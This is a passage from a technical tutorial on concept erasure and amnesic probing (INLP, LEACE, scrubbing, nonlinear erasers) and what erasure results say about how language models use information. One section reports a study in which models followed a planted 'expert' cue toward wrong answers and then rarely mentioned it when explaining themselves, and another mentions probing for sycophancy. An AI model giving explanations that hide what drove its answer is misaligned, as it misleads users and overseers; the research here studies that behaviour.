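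The random-direction control for dependency labels was faulty. INLP applied 779 projections in a space of 768 coordinates. Random directions are almost always linearly independent, so removing 768 of them deletes the whole hidden state, and the control could leave only rounding error. INLP's directions were not all independent, and it lowered the rank of the hidden states on the test sentences by only 629, from 739 to 110. Because the two edits removed different numbers of dimensions, the comparison is not evidence for or against the causal use of dependency labels. A fair control would have removed about 629 random directions.

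Erasing each of the three properties with LEACE lowered word accuracy more than random removal did. The gap was 7 points for dependency labels, 23 for fine parts of speech and 4 for coarse ones. In the version with hidden words, the corresponding gaps were 8, 19 and 6 points.

Mean projection lowered accuracy more than LEACE every time, although in theory the two erasers remove the same linear information. For dependency labels, accuracy fell from 94.1% by twice as much with mean projection as with LEACE. The extra drop must come from where mean projection moves the hidden states, which BERT's frozen output layer then handles badly. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend starting with mean projection because it is simpler, and adding LEACE if the controls leave the result in doubt. The larger drop is a reason to run LEACE from the start, though part of LEACE's own drop may have the same cause.

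With gold labels for dependency, accuracy reached 87.1% after INLP, 96.8% after mean projection and 96.6% after LEACE. INLP had therefore destroyed information that the labels could not replace. The recovery after the other two erasers is harder to interpret because the researchers had to alter BERT's output component so that it could accept the labels. Without labels, the altered component identified only 0.1% of words correctly after LEACE, whereas the original component had scored 86.8% on the same kind of edit. Much of the rise to 96.6% may therefore come from training the altered component. Training it on the edited states with no labels, or with shuffled ones, would show how much the labels contributed. The published figures also come from a single run.

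### Which layer uses part of speech

*LEACE* repeats the part-of-speech test on BERT one layer at a time, with words visible. The LEACE eraser, which removed 17 directions, had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. INLP, which removed 360, had its largest effect at layer 6. The paper treats the LEACE result as more reliable because removing hundreds of directions can do harm unrelated to part of speech.

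The original experiment also supports layer 11. Elazar and colleagues used INLP, but they subtracted the harm done by random removal before comparing layers. With visible words, removing coarse part of speech had its largest remaining effect, 41 points, at layer 11. With hidden words, the most important layers were 3 and 12. Which layers matter most therefore depends on whether BERT is reproducing a visible word or predicting a hidden one, so an experimenter has to test the task that the claim is about.

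Later layers can also rebuild a concept that was erased from a single layer. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports a faster recovery. It used LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent from every token after an early block of a network for astronomical data. One attention step later, a linear probe could read that measure almost as well as before the erasure.

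### Concept scrubbing

*Concept scrubbing*, which *LEACE* introduced, deals with this recovery by erasing the concept at every layer.

1. Compute the hidden states that enter the first layer.
2. Fit LEACE to them and apply the edit.
3. Run the layer on the edited states.
4. Fit a new eraser to the layer's output, apply it, and continue in this way to the last layer.

The order of fitting matters because each edit changes the hidden states that reach later layers. If the erasers are all fitted to the unedited network and then applied together, later ones may miss the concept because earlier edits have changed how it is represented. INLP is unsuitable for scrubbing because the damage it does to other information accumulates across layers until the output is gibberish.

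The paper used scrubbing to test whether LLaMA and Pythia language models rely on part of speech. It fitted the erasers on about 4 million tokens that a tagging program had labelled, and evaluated the models on about 4 million more. The control removed a random subspace of the same rank at each layer. The table gives prediction loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower values are better. The last column is for a model that ignores context and predicts each token according to how common it is.

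| Model | No edit | Random removal | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
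| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The paper takes these results as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. It also notes that using SAL alone would have overestimated this reliance, because SAL does more collateral damage.

LEACE also overestimates the reliance, as the frequency column shows. After scrubbing, Pythia 6.9B had a loss of 3.57 bits per byte, compared with 2.66 for the frequency baseline, which uses no context. A model missing only part-of-speech information could still predict from token frequencies, so its absence cannot account for the whole loss. At least 0.9 bits per byte must come from later layers mishandling hidden states unlike any in training. The same is true of Pythia 160M and 12B. In the LLaMA models, the loss after LEACE stayed well below the baseline, so their results are compatible with a large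 effect of part of speech, though the table cannot separate that effect from damage caused by unfamiliar hidden states.

The random-direction control does not reveal this problem. It added 0.02 bits in Pythia 6.9B, because a few random directions out of 4,096 carry very little of the information the network stores.

*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) later scrubbed phrase structure and dependency structure from networks for translation and for turning sentences into formal representations of their meaning, and compared performance before and after. A lower bound like the frequency baseline would be useful in any such comparison. *LEACE* calls for tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech that measure whether behaviour changes in the expected way.

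### Why random directions are a weak control

Removing k random directions from a space of d coordinates removes, on average, k/d of any fixed vector's squared length. For BERT, this is 0.13% for one direction and 2.2% for 17, and neither removal will change the network's behavior much. A low-rank eraser that affects the network at all will therefore have a larger effect than this control, whatever information it removes.

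*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) compares LEACE with the removal of random directions in newer models, two versions of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3.1. Fresh probes for traits such as sycophancy scored 89.3% on average before any edit. They scored the same after the removal of one random direction, 89.1% after the removal of 20, and 66.3% after rank-one LEACE. The 66.3% score also shows that an eraser fitted on 120 examples leaves part of the concept readable in new ones. Razdan and Balamurugan did not generate any text after erasure, so the experiment tests the eraser and not the models' use of the traits.

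A weak random-direction control also makes null results unreliable. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) tested amnesic probing on a task whose correct answer depends on exactly two known features. A model has to decide whether a sentence still follows after one noun phrase replaces another. "I have a dog" implies "I have an animal", but "I don't have a dog" does not imply "I don't have an animal". The two features are the relation between the phrases (here, *animal* is more general) and whether the context preserves or reverses that relation, a property called monotonicity.

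The experiment applied INLP to the last hidden state of several trained models. The table gives the results for a version of RoBERTa-large that solved 79.8% of the problems before any edit.

| Erased | Probe accuracy before (%) | Probe accuracy after (%) | Change in task accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | 80.6 | 40.2 | +0.1 |
| Monotonicity | 87.7 | 41.4 | −0.1 |
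| Both, as one combined label | 64.5 | 20.5 | +0.3 |
| The correct answer itself | 78.1 | 40.6 | −1.6 |

By the usual rule, these results would mean that the model uses neither feature and barely uses its encoding of the correct answer when it produces that answer. In a second model, erasing the answer lowered accuracy by 16.5 points. Rozanova and colleagues suggest that INLP removed too little from a large and highly redundant hidden state.

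The last row also shows that the erasure was incomplete for the model's final classifier, which still predicts the answer with 78% accuracy from the edited states. If that classifier is linear, as the researchers describe it, INLP cannot have removed the linear information, and the new probe failed to find it. If it contains a nonlinear layer, as RoBERTa's standard classifier does, it may have used nonlinear information instead. Erasing the task's own answer is therefore a useful trial run, because if performance survives it, a null result for any other concept at that point in the network is uninformative.

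### Keeping only the concept

Rozanova and colleagues propose reversing the edit with *mnestic probing*, which keeps only the directions that INLP found and deletes the rest, replacing h with (I − P)h instead of Ph. If the network can do its task with those few directions, they hold information that it can use. The test compares small subspaces, where the choice of directions makes a visible difference.

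Adding the directions for the correct answer or for the combined features raised task accuracy steeply, and adding those for the relation between the phrases raised it almost as steeply. Adding the directions for monotonicity did not raise accuracy much faster than adding random directions, so the test did not show that the classifier depends on monotonicity.

This experiment also needs random directions as a control. Keeping three random directions sometimes matched the full model's accuracy and sometimes fell far below it, so the experimenter has to make many draws and compare the mnestic result with their whole range. The random subspaces must also be the same size as the one being tested, because accuracy tends to rise with the number of directions kept.

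Mnestic probing tests whether the information it keeps is sufficient, while amnesic probing tests whether the network gets worse without that information. Barez and colleagues draw a similar contrast between amnesic probing and *activation patching*, which copies part of a hidden state from the run on one input into the run on another. Patching can test whether the part a probe reads is enough to produce the behaviour.

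### A false claim that passes both controls

The earlier example with two nouns shows how amnesic probing can go wrong even when the controls succeed. The network's output depends only on the subject's number W. Yet erasing the nearest noun's number Z, which agrees with W in 80% of sentences, lowers the network's accuracy from 98% to 80%.

Suppose the separate axes for W and Z are in a hidden state with 768 coordinates. Removing one random direction shortens the axis for W by about 0.1% on average, so accuracy stays at 98%. The real eraser lowered accuracy far more, so the experiment passes the random-direction control.

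Next the experimenter restores the gold labels for Z. The eraser left W − 0.6Z plus noise, so a retrained output layer that receives Z can add 0.6Z back and recover W. Accuracy returns to about 97%, close to the 98% it would reach with the labels and no erasure. The experiment passes the gold-label control too, and the experimenter wrongly reports that the network relies on the nearest noun.

The random-direction control misses the mistake because a random direction has no special connection with W. The gold-label control misses it because the eraser damaged W by mixing Z into it, and supplying Z can undo that damage. A mnestic test would miss it too, because the erased direction, (0.6, 1), contains part of W, so keeping only that direction leaves the network right in about 85% of sentences.

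Breaking the correlation between the two numbers does reveal the problem. Accuracy stays at 98% if the experimenter either refits the eraser on sentences in which the numbers are independent or uses TC-LEACE to erase Z within each value of W.

A modified control also works. It shuffles the labels for Z among sentences with the same W, then fits an eraser to the shuffled labels. These labels correlate with W as strongly as the real ones but contain no further information about the nearest noun. The table gives the accuracy of a network that reads only W and of one that reads only Z, each scored on the noun it reads.

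| Eraser fitted to | Network that reads W | Network that reads Z |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels for Z | 80% | 40% |
| Labels shuffled within each W | 40% | 80% |

If the network relies on the nearest noun, erasure with the real labels lowers performance more than erasure with shuffled labels. If it doesn't, the shuffled labels lead to the larger drop, so the drop to 80% is not evidence that the network uses Z.

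Before fitting any eraser, the experimenter can also test the unedited network on sentences in which the two nouns differ. This network is as accurate on those sentences as on the rest, which suggests that the nearest noun has no influence. All these remedies require the experimenter to know about W and have labels for it, so they don't protect against a correlated feature that nobody has thought of.

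### Controls fitted in the same way as the eraser

Random directions also differ from an eraser's directions in how much the hidden states vary along them. An eraser may remove a direction with a large variance, and any edit of that size might harm the network. The experimenter can calculate the size of the edit beforehand. For a two-valued concept, LEACE's mean squared edit is (c·c) / (β·c), where c is the covariance between the hidden state and the concept and β is the least-squares probe. For an orthogonal projection that removes a direction v of length 1 from the centred hidden states, it is v·Σv, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states.

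Recent experiments therefore use stricter controls. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), which erased negation, sentiment and entailment from BERT, matched its random erasures to LEACE in both rank and energy. The astronomy study also fitted LEACE to shuffled labels. The share of variance explained by a redshift probe fell from 0.918 to 0.865 after erasure with the real labels, but only to 0.908 after erasure with the shuffled ones.

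Researchers also have to decide in advance how the controls will affect the conclusion. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) counts a feature as causal if a probe can read it, erasing it lowers task performance, the drop is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the drop exceeds that from erasing a random subspace. The study also ran shuffled-label controls, but its rule does not require the effect to exceed them.

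*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter in a current language model. The experiment used multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. This cue made Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B give that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When then asked to explain their answers, the models rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanation still used the cue.

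The test found a direction that encoded which option the cue had named and erased it at the last token before the answer. It then measured how far the next-word probabilities moved at the start of the explanation. A score of 1 meant that the erasure had as much effect as changing the cue. Two controls applied the same procedure to a random direction drawn to match the covariance of the hidden states and to a direction fitted to shuffled cue labels.

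In Llama-3.2-3B, the linear model of the cue explained 95% of the variance in how hidden states changed with the cue. Erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0028, small but clearly different from zero. This exceeded the effect of the covariance-matched direction in all three repetitions, even though that control's edit was about 1.9 times as large. But the shuffled-label direction produced 61% to 76% of the effect with an edit of about the same size. Eftekharizadeh had decided beforehand that a control had to produce reliably less than half the effect, so the result failed this test. With only the covariance-matched control, the experiment would have appeared to show that the explanation used the cue.

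Even if the test fails, the explanation might still depend on the cue through another layer or a nonlinear code. Shuffling the labels also changed which pairs of options the fitting procedure compared, so this control removed more than the cue's identity.

Results from a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, show why the final measurement needs fresh data. On the data used to choose the design, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0018, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. On the test data, the estimate was −0.0006 and the interval included zero. The same model passed a related test that replaced the cue's value instead of erasing it, but the real edit was about three times as large as the shuffled-label edit and twelve times as large as the covariance-matched one. The edits differed in size because hidden states varied much more along some directions than others, even though all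 the directions had length 1. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and the difference in size, which is enough on its own to explain the effect.

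## What survives a linear erasure

Linear guardedness makes the average hidden state the same for every value of a concept. The later layers of a network are nonlinear, though, and can respond to differences that remain when the averages are equal. A concept can therefore survive a linear erasure that worked as designed, and the network can still use it.

### Equal means on a square

Suppose four hidden states lie at the corners of a square, with Z = +1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and Z = −1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both class means are (0, 0), so neither coordinate covaries with Z. Z is therefore already linearly guarded, and LEACE leaves all four points unchanged.

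A hidden layer with two units is enough to read Z:

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

| Hidden state | Z | (a, b) | a + b | (a, b) after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | (2, 0) | 2 | (1.5, −0.5) |
| (−1, −1) | +1 | (0, 2) | 2 | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The layer also makes the concept linearly decodable. The class means of (a, b) are (1, 1) and (0, 0), and a linear probe on the layer's output would classify every example correctly.

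The last column shows a second LEACE edit, fitted to (a, b). Both classes now have mean (0.5, 0.5), but a − b is still 2 or −2 in one class and 0 in the other, so another hidden layer could compute Z from |a − b|. Concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer, can therefore still leave a concept in a form the network can use.

### What a classifier's labels can reveal

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* proves that, under certain assumptions, a linear output layer with two labels cannot recover a concept after linear erasure. It also shows that a layer with more than two labels can sometimes recover it. Early work on INLP and amnesic probing had assumed that no linear output layer could.

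A two-label linear classifier divides the space of hidden states along one flat boundary. Predicting Z from its label means assigning a value of Z to each side, so the prediction is itself a linear classifier of Z. If no linear classifier of Z beats the majority guess, predicting Z from the label doesn't either. With balanced classes, if no linear classifier beats guessing by more than ε, the shares of the two classes that receive a given label differ by at most 2ε.

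The theorem uses a stricter measure of guardedness than LEACE. It allows the predictor of Z only two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ, so the predictor's loss depends only on how many inputs it gets right. LEACE guarantees nothing about accuracy. On the square, the cut x₁ + x₂ > 1 separates (1, 1) from the other points and classifies three of the four correctly. The resulting label gives 0.31 bits of information about Z, out of a possible one bit, even though the points are linearly guarded in LEACE's sense.

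With balanced classes, the stricter condition means that no linear cut beats 50% accuracy. If this holds exactly, every half-space has the same probability under both classes. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the two distributions are then identical, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can recover the concept. Real erasers meet the condition only approximately. In a space with hundreds of coordinates, several cuts together may identify the concept even when each alone does barely better than guessing.

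A classifier with more than two labels can combine cuts in this way. The paper's construction gives each corner of the square its own label, with weights α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1). A *softmax* turns the four scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With α = 3, the scores at (1, 1) are 6, 0, −6 and 0, and the matching label gets a probability of 99.5%. The label with the largest score identifies the corner, which determines Z. The scores are linear in the hidden state, so no linear predictor can get Z from them, but choosing the largest score is a nonlinear step. The same construction works whenever flat boundaries divide the space into regions where Z is constant.

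The researchers tested this on BERT representations of biographies, using RLACE to remove gender until a linear classifier could predict it at most 2 percentage points more accurately than guessing the majority class. They then trained softmax classifiers whose labels served only to reveal gender, and those with four to eight labels recovered it perfectly. Two-label classifiers trained to distinguish professions revealed much less about gender.

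The experiment shows what a softmax can extract when trained to do so. A language model's output layer is trained to predict words instead and may not extract the same information. But it also applies a softmax over thousands of labels, so a linear erasure in the last hidden state can't be assumed complete just because the output layer is linear.

### How later layers rebuild a concept

Erasing a concept in an earlier layer leaves more nonlinear steps after the erasure. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* followed one concept, a galaxy's spatial extent, through these steps in AION-1, a network trained on telescope data. The paper measured spatial extent by how much of a galaxy's light falls outside a small central aperture. AION-1 represents each galaxy with 585 tokens, nine for brightness measurements and dust and 576 for image patches.

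The LEACE eraser and shuffled-label control from the previous section each removed one direction after the first of 12 blocks. New linear probes then predicted spatial extent and redshift, a measure of distance, from the average of each galaxy's tokens. The table gives the share of variance the probes explained in 13,551 test galaxies.

| Stage | Extent: no edit | Extent: LEACE | Extent: shuffled | Redshift: no edit | Redshift: LEACE | Redshift: shuffled |
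|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 output (edited) | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.902 | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| After block 2's attention | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.912 | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
| Block 2 output | 0.915 | 0.910 | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.817 | 0.830 |
| End of the encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.932 | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

Spatial extent recovered within one attention step, but the study describes redshift as recovering only partly, because the loss fell from 0.105 at the edit to 0.054 at the end. In between, however, the loss nearly disappeared after block 2's attention and then grew again. The rebuilt information evidently did not fully replace what LEACE had removed, although some of the later loss also appeared with the shuffled labels.

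The network does use spatial extent. When the researchers replaced each image with a point-like source of the same brightness, the share of the variance in redshift explained by the trained prediction component fell from 0.931 to 0.556. The loss was largest for the most extended galaxies. An experimenter who saw only a small effect from the erasure could have wrongly concluded that the network does not use spatial extent.

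Attention adds its output to the hidden states it reads. The average of the edited states no longer covaried with spatial extent, so the signal readable after block 2's attention must have come from that output. The eraser had edited every token, so attention could not have copied the signal from an unedited one.

One likely source of the surviving information is the difference between tokens. The researchers fitted LEACE to token averages, and its guarantee does not cover individual tokens. Suppose each galaxy has two one-dimensional tokens, with values 2 and −2 if the galaxy is extended and 1 and −1 if it is compact. The average is 0 in both cases, so LEACE erases nothing. If the next layer replaces negative values with zero, the averages become 1 and 0.5, and a linear probe can tell the two types apart.

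The other likely source is nonlinear information within each token, as in the square example. The study does not establish which source the network used, or whether the network recomputed the old representation or formed a new one.

### Erasing with kernels

Nonlinear erasers are meant to remove information that linear ones leave. An early approach expands the hidden state into a longer list of features and erases the concept linearly from that list. A *kernel* is a function that computes dot products between such lists without writing them out. For two coordinates, a degree-2 polynomial kernel corresponds, up to constant factors, to the features 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. On the square, x₁x₂ equals Z, so an eraser can remove the concept by deleting that feature.

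The edited list of features may not correspond to any hidden state. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, their product cannot be 0. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a network to find a hidden state whose features are close to the edited ones. They chose what to remove by running RLACE's game between a projection and a probe in an approximate feature space.

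After linear erasure of gender from GloVe and BERT representations, kernel classifiers still recovered it with more than 99% accuracy. An eraser that used a kernel prevented classifiers with the same kernel from recovering the concept, but classifiers with other kernels still could.

The eight sentences used earlier to separate accuracy from guardedness show why. One coordinate is −1, −1, −1 and 3 in the singular sentences and 1, 1, 1 and −3 in the plural ones. Its mean is 0 and its mean square is 3 in both classes, so an eraser that equalises the class averages of features up to degree 2 has nothing to change. A degree-3 reader can still compute x³ − 5x, which is positive for every singular sentence and negative for every plural one.

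Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that linear erasure in a feature space protects only against linear predictors that use those features. It would guarantee that the features are independent of the erased concept only if the features were approximately Gaussian.

### Matching whole distributions

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduced LEOPARD, which looks for an orthogonal projection that gives hidden states the same distribution for every value of the concept. It measures the mismatch by the distance between class means in the features of a Gaussian kernel, which is zero only when the distributions are identical. On the square, projecting onto x₁ works because each class has one point with x₁ = 1 and one with x₁ = −1.

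The user chooses how many directions to keep. A second version, Cascaded LEOPARD, first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE, because distribution matching alone was poor at removing strong linear signals. On GloVe vectors, the cascaded version kept 125 of 300 directions and reduced a nonlinear classifier's accuracy on gender to 51.8%, where guessing gives 50%. The vectors' correlation with human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.64.

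On BERT representations of biographies, however, it had to remove 618 of 768 directions to lower gender-prediction accuracy to 55.9%. Removing that many random directions would delete about 80% of a typical vector's squared length. An amnesic test using this edit would have the same problem as one that removes hundreds of INLP directions.

Obliviator, the eraser that Akbari and colleagues introduced, trains a network to transform the hidden states. Its training objective uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

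HSIC ≈ (1/n²) trace(KHLH)

For n inputs, K holds the kernel similarities between their edited states, L holds those between their labels, and H subtracts the averages. The value is high when inputs with similar edited states also tend to have similar labels. With suitable kernels and unlimited data, it is zero only if the edited states and the labels are independent. Earlier kernel methods edited the features. Obliviator instead computes features from the edited state, so it tests whether a nonlinear predictor could still use that state.

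Obliviator alternates between two steps.

1. Train an encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept, while keeping the HSIC with the original state, the encoder's input and, if available, the task labels high.
2. Find functions of the output that correlate strongly with what should remain and not at all with the concept. Use them as the input for the next encoder.

The gradual procedure is meant to preserve weak task information that a single optimisation would probably discard. However, its output may have a different number of coordinates from the original hidden state, in which case an experimenter cannot put it back into the network for a causal test.

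### Staying near natural hidden states

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, keep the original coordinates and restrict where an edit can move each hidden state. They assume that natural hidden states lie near a *manifold*, a possibly curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Their *manifold constraint hypothesis* is that, among edits that remove the same amount of a concept, those that stay on this surface damage other concepts less.

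MANCE repeats four steps for each hidden state.

1. Use a small nonlinear probe to find the direction in which its prediction of the concept changes fastest.
2. Find the nearest unedited hidden states and the main directions in which they vary.
3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies within these directions, giving more weight to those with more variation.
4. Move the state along the result, by no more than a fixed fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

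The method trains a new probe every eight rounds because removing the easiest signal can expose another. The strongest version, MANCE++, begins with LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. In the square example, which has only two dimensions, this leaves nothing, but removing two dimensions out of hundreds usually loses little.

Avitan and colleagues tested 119 settings: 39 combined 13 language models with three concepts (sycophancy, gender and safety), and 80 used attributes of celebrity photographs. They measured leakage as a nonlinear probe's accuracy minus that of the majority guess. In each setting they limited how much accuracy on control concepts could fall, then chose the step with the least leakage within that limit. The table gives average leakage in percentage points for the language models. It also gives the number of settings where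 the method met the limit and, of those, the number where it came within half a point of the majority guess.

| Eraser | Leakage, 1-point limit | At chance | Leakage, 5-point limit | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7 of 38 | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 13 of 35 | 1.8 | 24 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |
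| MANCE++ without the manifold constraint | 5.7 | 7 of 20 | 10.0 | 11 of 32 |

MANCE++ removed the most, but its average leakage of 0.0 overstates how much. Leakage can be negative when a probe does worse than the majority guess, and negative values cancel positive ones. Avitan and colleagues also selected each method's best step using the same test scores they report, which favours methods with many steps over a single edit such as LEACE. The figures for Obliviator are also inconsistent. Another table in the paper shows it meeting the 1-point limit in only 13 of the 39 settings, with no leakage in those.

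The last row supports the manifold hypothesis less strongly than it appears to. The unconstrained version used the full direction from the probe and also replaced the cap on each state's movement with one fixed multiplier, so some of its damage may come from moving states too far. A fairer comparison would move each state the same distance with and without the constraint.

An edit that keeps hidden states close to natural ones would be valuable in a causal test, because frozen layers can mishandle unfamiliar states. Avitan and colleagues scored the edited states with probes, so their results do not show how a network's later layers would process them.

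### Erasing by reconstruction

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder turns a hidden state h into a code s. The decoder has to rebuild h from s and the concept's label Z. The training loss is

‖h − d(s, Z)‖² + λ HSIC(s, Z)

The decoder receives Z separately, so the code does not have to contain Z, and the second term penalises any dependence of the code on Z. On the square, the encoder can keep s = x₁, which is independent of Z. The decoder then returns (s, sZ), which reproduces every point.

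Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect, a code independent of the concept keeps as much information about the hidden state as any such code can. That maximum is H(h | Z), the same limit that Chowdhury and colleagues derived. The theorem assumes that the concept is independent of everything else the hidden state encodes. Ordinary text violates this assumption because the subject's grammatical number is correlated with that of the nearest noun. In a simulation, small violations caused correspondingly small losses.

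The table roughly compares the methods on biographies encoded by BERT. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured the first four rows, and Simai and colleagues measured the last three with different classifiers. KRaM is an earlier nonlinear eraser that spreads out the hidden states within each class.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
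| Cascaded LEOPARD, 150 directions kept | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 directions kept | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Obliviator without profession labels | about 56 | about 56 |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56 | about 61 |
| Encoder–decoder | about 56 | about 74 |

The encoder–decoder preserved far more profession information than Obliviator at the same gender-prediction accuracy, without using profession labels. It also did better on three other language models. But Saillenfest and Lemberger report that always guessing the majority gender is correct 53.5% of the time, so an accuracy of 56% probably means that a little gender information remains.

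BERT cannot process the code s directly. The decoder can map s back to BERT's coordinates, but the experimenter has to give it a value of Z, which makes the result a counterfactual intervention instead of an erasure. Simai and colleagues used the decoder this way to make the language model Qwen2.5-7B less toxic. They added the difference between the decoder's outputs for "non-toxic" and "toxic" to the last hidden state. At one strength, the average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074, while perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to the unedited model, rose from 3.44 to 3.81.

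### Whether nonlinear erasure is possible in general

*LEACE* conjectures that nonlinear erasure is intractable in general. The newer methods show that an eraser can defeat a particular kind of trained probe with a modest loss of other information, but they do not refute the conjecture. The theorem by Simai and colleagues describes what a perfect result would guarantee, but training on a finite sample may not achieve it.

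Low probe scores cannot show that a concept is gone either, because a different probe may still recover it. Akbari and colleagues recovered concepts from the output of earlier nonlinear erasers. Avitan and colleagues then found that Obliviator did not reduce gender prediction to chance accuracy in any of their 13 language models within the 5-point limit. Their evaluation used a small network with 128 hidden units, and they state that its scores do not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

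For a causal experiment, the erasure only has to make the concept unrecoverable by the network's frozen later layers, not by every possible classifier. The experimenter can check this by running those layers on the edited states and looking for the concept in their outputs, which tests the nonlinear operations that the network actually performs.

### Checks after an erasure

1. **Test the probes first.** Each kind of probe should predict the concept from unedited states and fail on shuffled labels. If it fails on unedited states, its failure after the edit is not evidence of erasure.
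2. **Refit a linear probe at the edited layer.** If its held-out loss is clearly below that of a constant guess, even the linear erasure is incomplete.
3. **Refit several nonlinear readers at the same layer.** Include a small neural network and classifiers with at least two different kernels. If any of them beats the constant guess, the concept remains available to nonlinear layers, and a finding of no effect applies only to the linear information.
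4. **Probe single tokens as well as averages.** An eraser fitted to token averages may leave the concept readable in individual tokens, and the reverse can happen with nonlinear readers that combine several tokens.
5. **Refit linear probes at later layers.** Start after the next attention step and the next feed-forward step, then continue with the output of every remaining layer. Compare the scores with those from the unedited network and from an eraser fitted to shuffled labels. Any clear rise above the constant guess is a warning. A score close to the unedited one, such as 0.909 against 0.912 in AION-1, means that the network has rebuilt a readable form of the concept, so unchanged behaviour is no evidence that it does not use the concept.
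6. **Account for correlated labels.** As with the chest X-rays, compare the scores with a guess based on the task label alone, and repeat the probes within each label. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* reports 53.7% for a linear reader and 54.8% for a nonlinear one, against 58.0% for the best guess from the task label. Scores this low still do not rule out leakage among inputs with the same label.

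## What an erasure result says about causal use

Complete linear erasure provides an exact guarantee about the edited hidden states. To make a claim about the network, the experimenter also needs the change in output and the results of the controls.

### The exact scope of a linear result

Let h′ be the edited hidden state and θ any fixed list of weights. After a complete linear erasure of Z,

E[θ·h′ | Z = z] = θ·μ for every value z

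where μ is the overall mean of the edited states. Every linear read of the state therefore has the same average for every value of the concept. This includes the reads that the network itself makes. If the output layer reads h′ directly, the average score of *locks* is the same for singular and plural subjects.

The averages are equal on the data used to fit the eraser, but they can differ again on a different mix of inputs, such as sentences in which one noun is always singular and the other plural.

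Later nonlinear steps can still use differences in variance, as when one class lies farther from the mean than the other. They can also use interactions between tokens, because attention multiplies values read from different tokens, and two tokens can reveal the concept together even if neither does alone. They can also use copies of the concept at tokens that the edit missed. Elazar and colleagues, for example, fitted INLP without the special tokens that BERT adds to its input, and left those tokens unedited when they erased a property from earlier layers.

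Normalisation is another nonlinear step, because it divides each hidden state by a measure of that state's size. Suppose two singular sentences have the state (1, 0), and two plural ones have the states (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both class means are (1, 0), so a linear eraser has nothing to remove. Dividing each state by its length leaves the singular states at (1, 0) and moves the plural ones to (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), so the first coordinate now separates the classes perfectly.

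The result can therefore depend on whether the edit comes before or after normalisation. GPT-2 and Llama normalise a copy of the hidden state before each attention or feed-forward step, then add the step's output to the unnormalised state. An edit to the unnormalised state also changes the copy, but normalisation can make the class means differ again. If only the normalised copy is edited, the step's linear reads are guaranteed to have equal class means, but the concept remains in the unnormalised state passed to later steps.

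BERT normalises at the end of each layer, so the next layer receives an edited output directly. But its word-prediction component applies a nonlinear function and another normalisation before computing the final word scores.

### Three outcomes and their rival explanations

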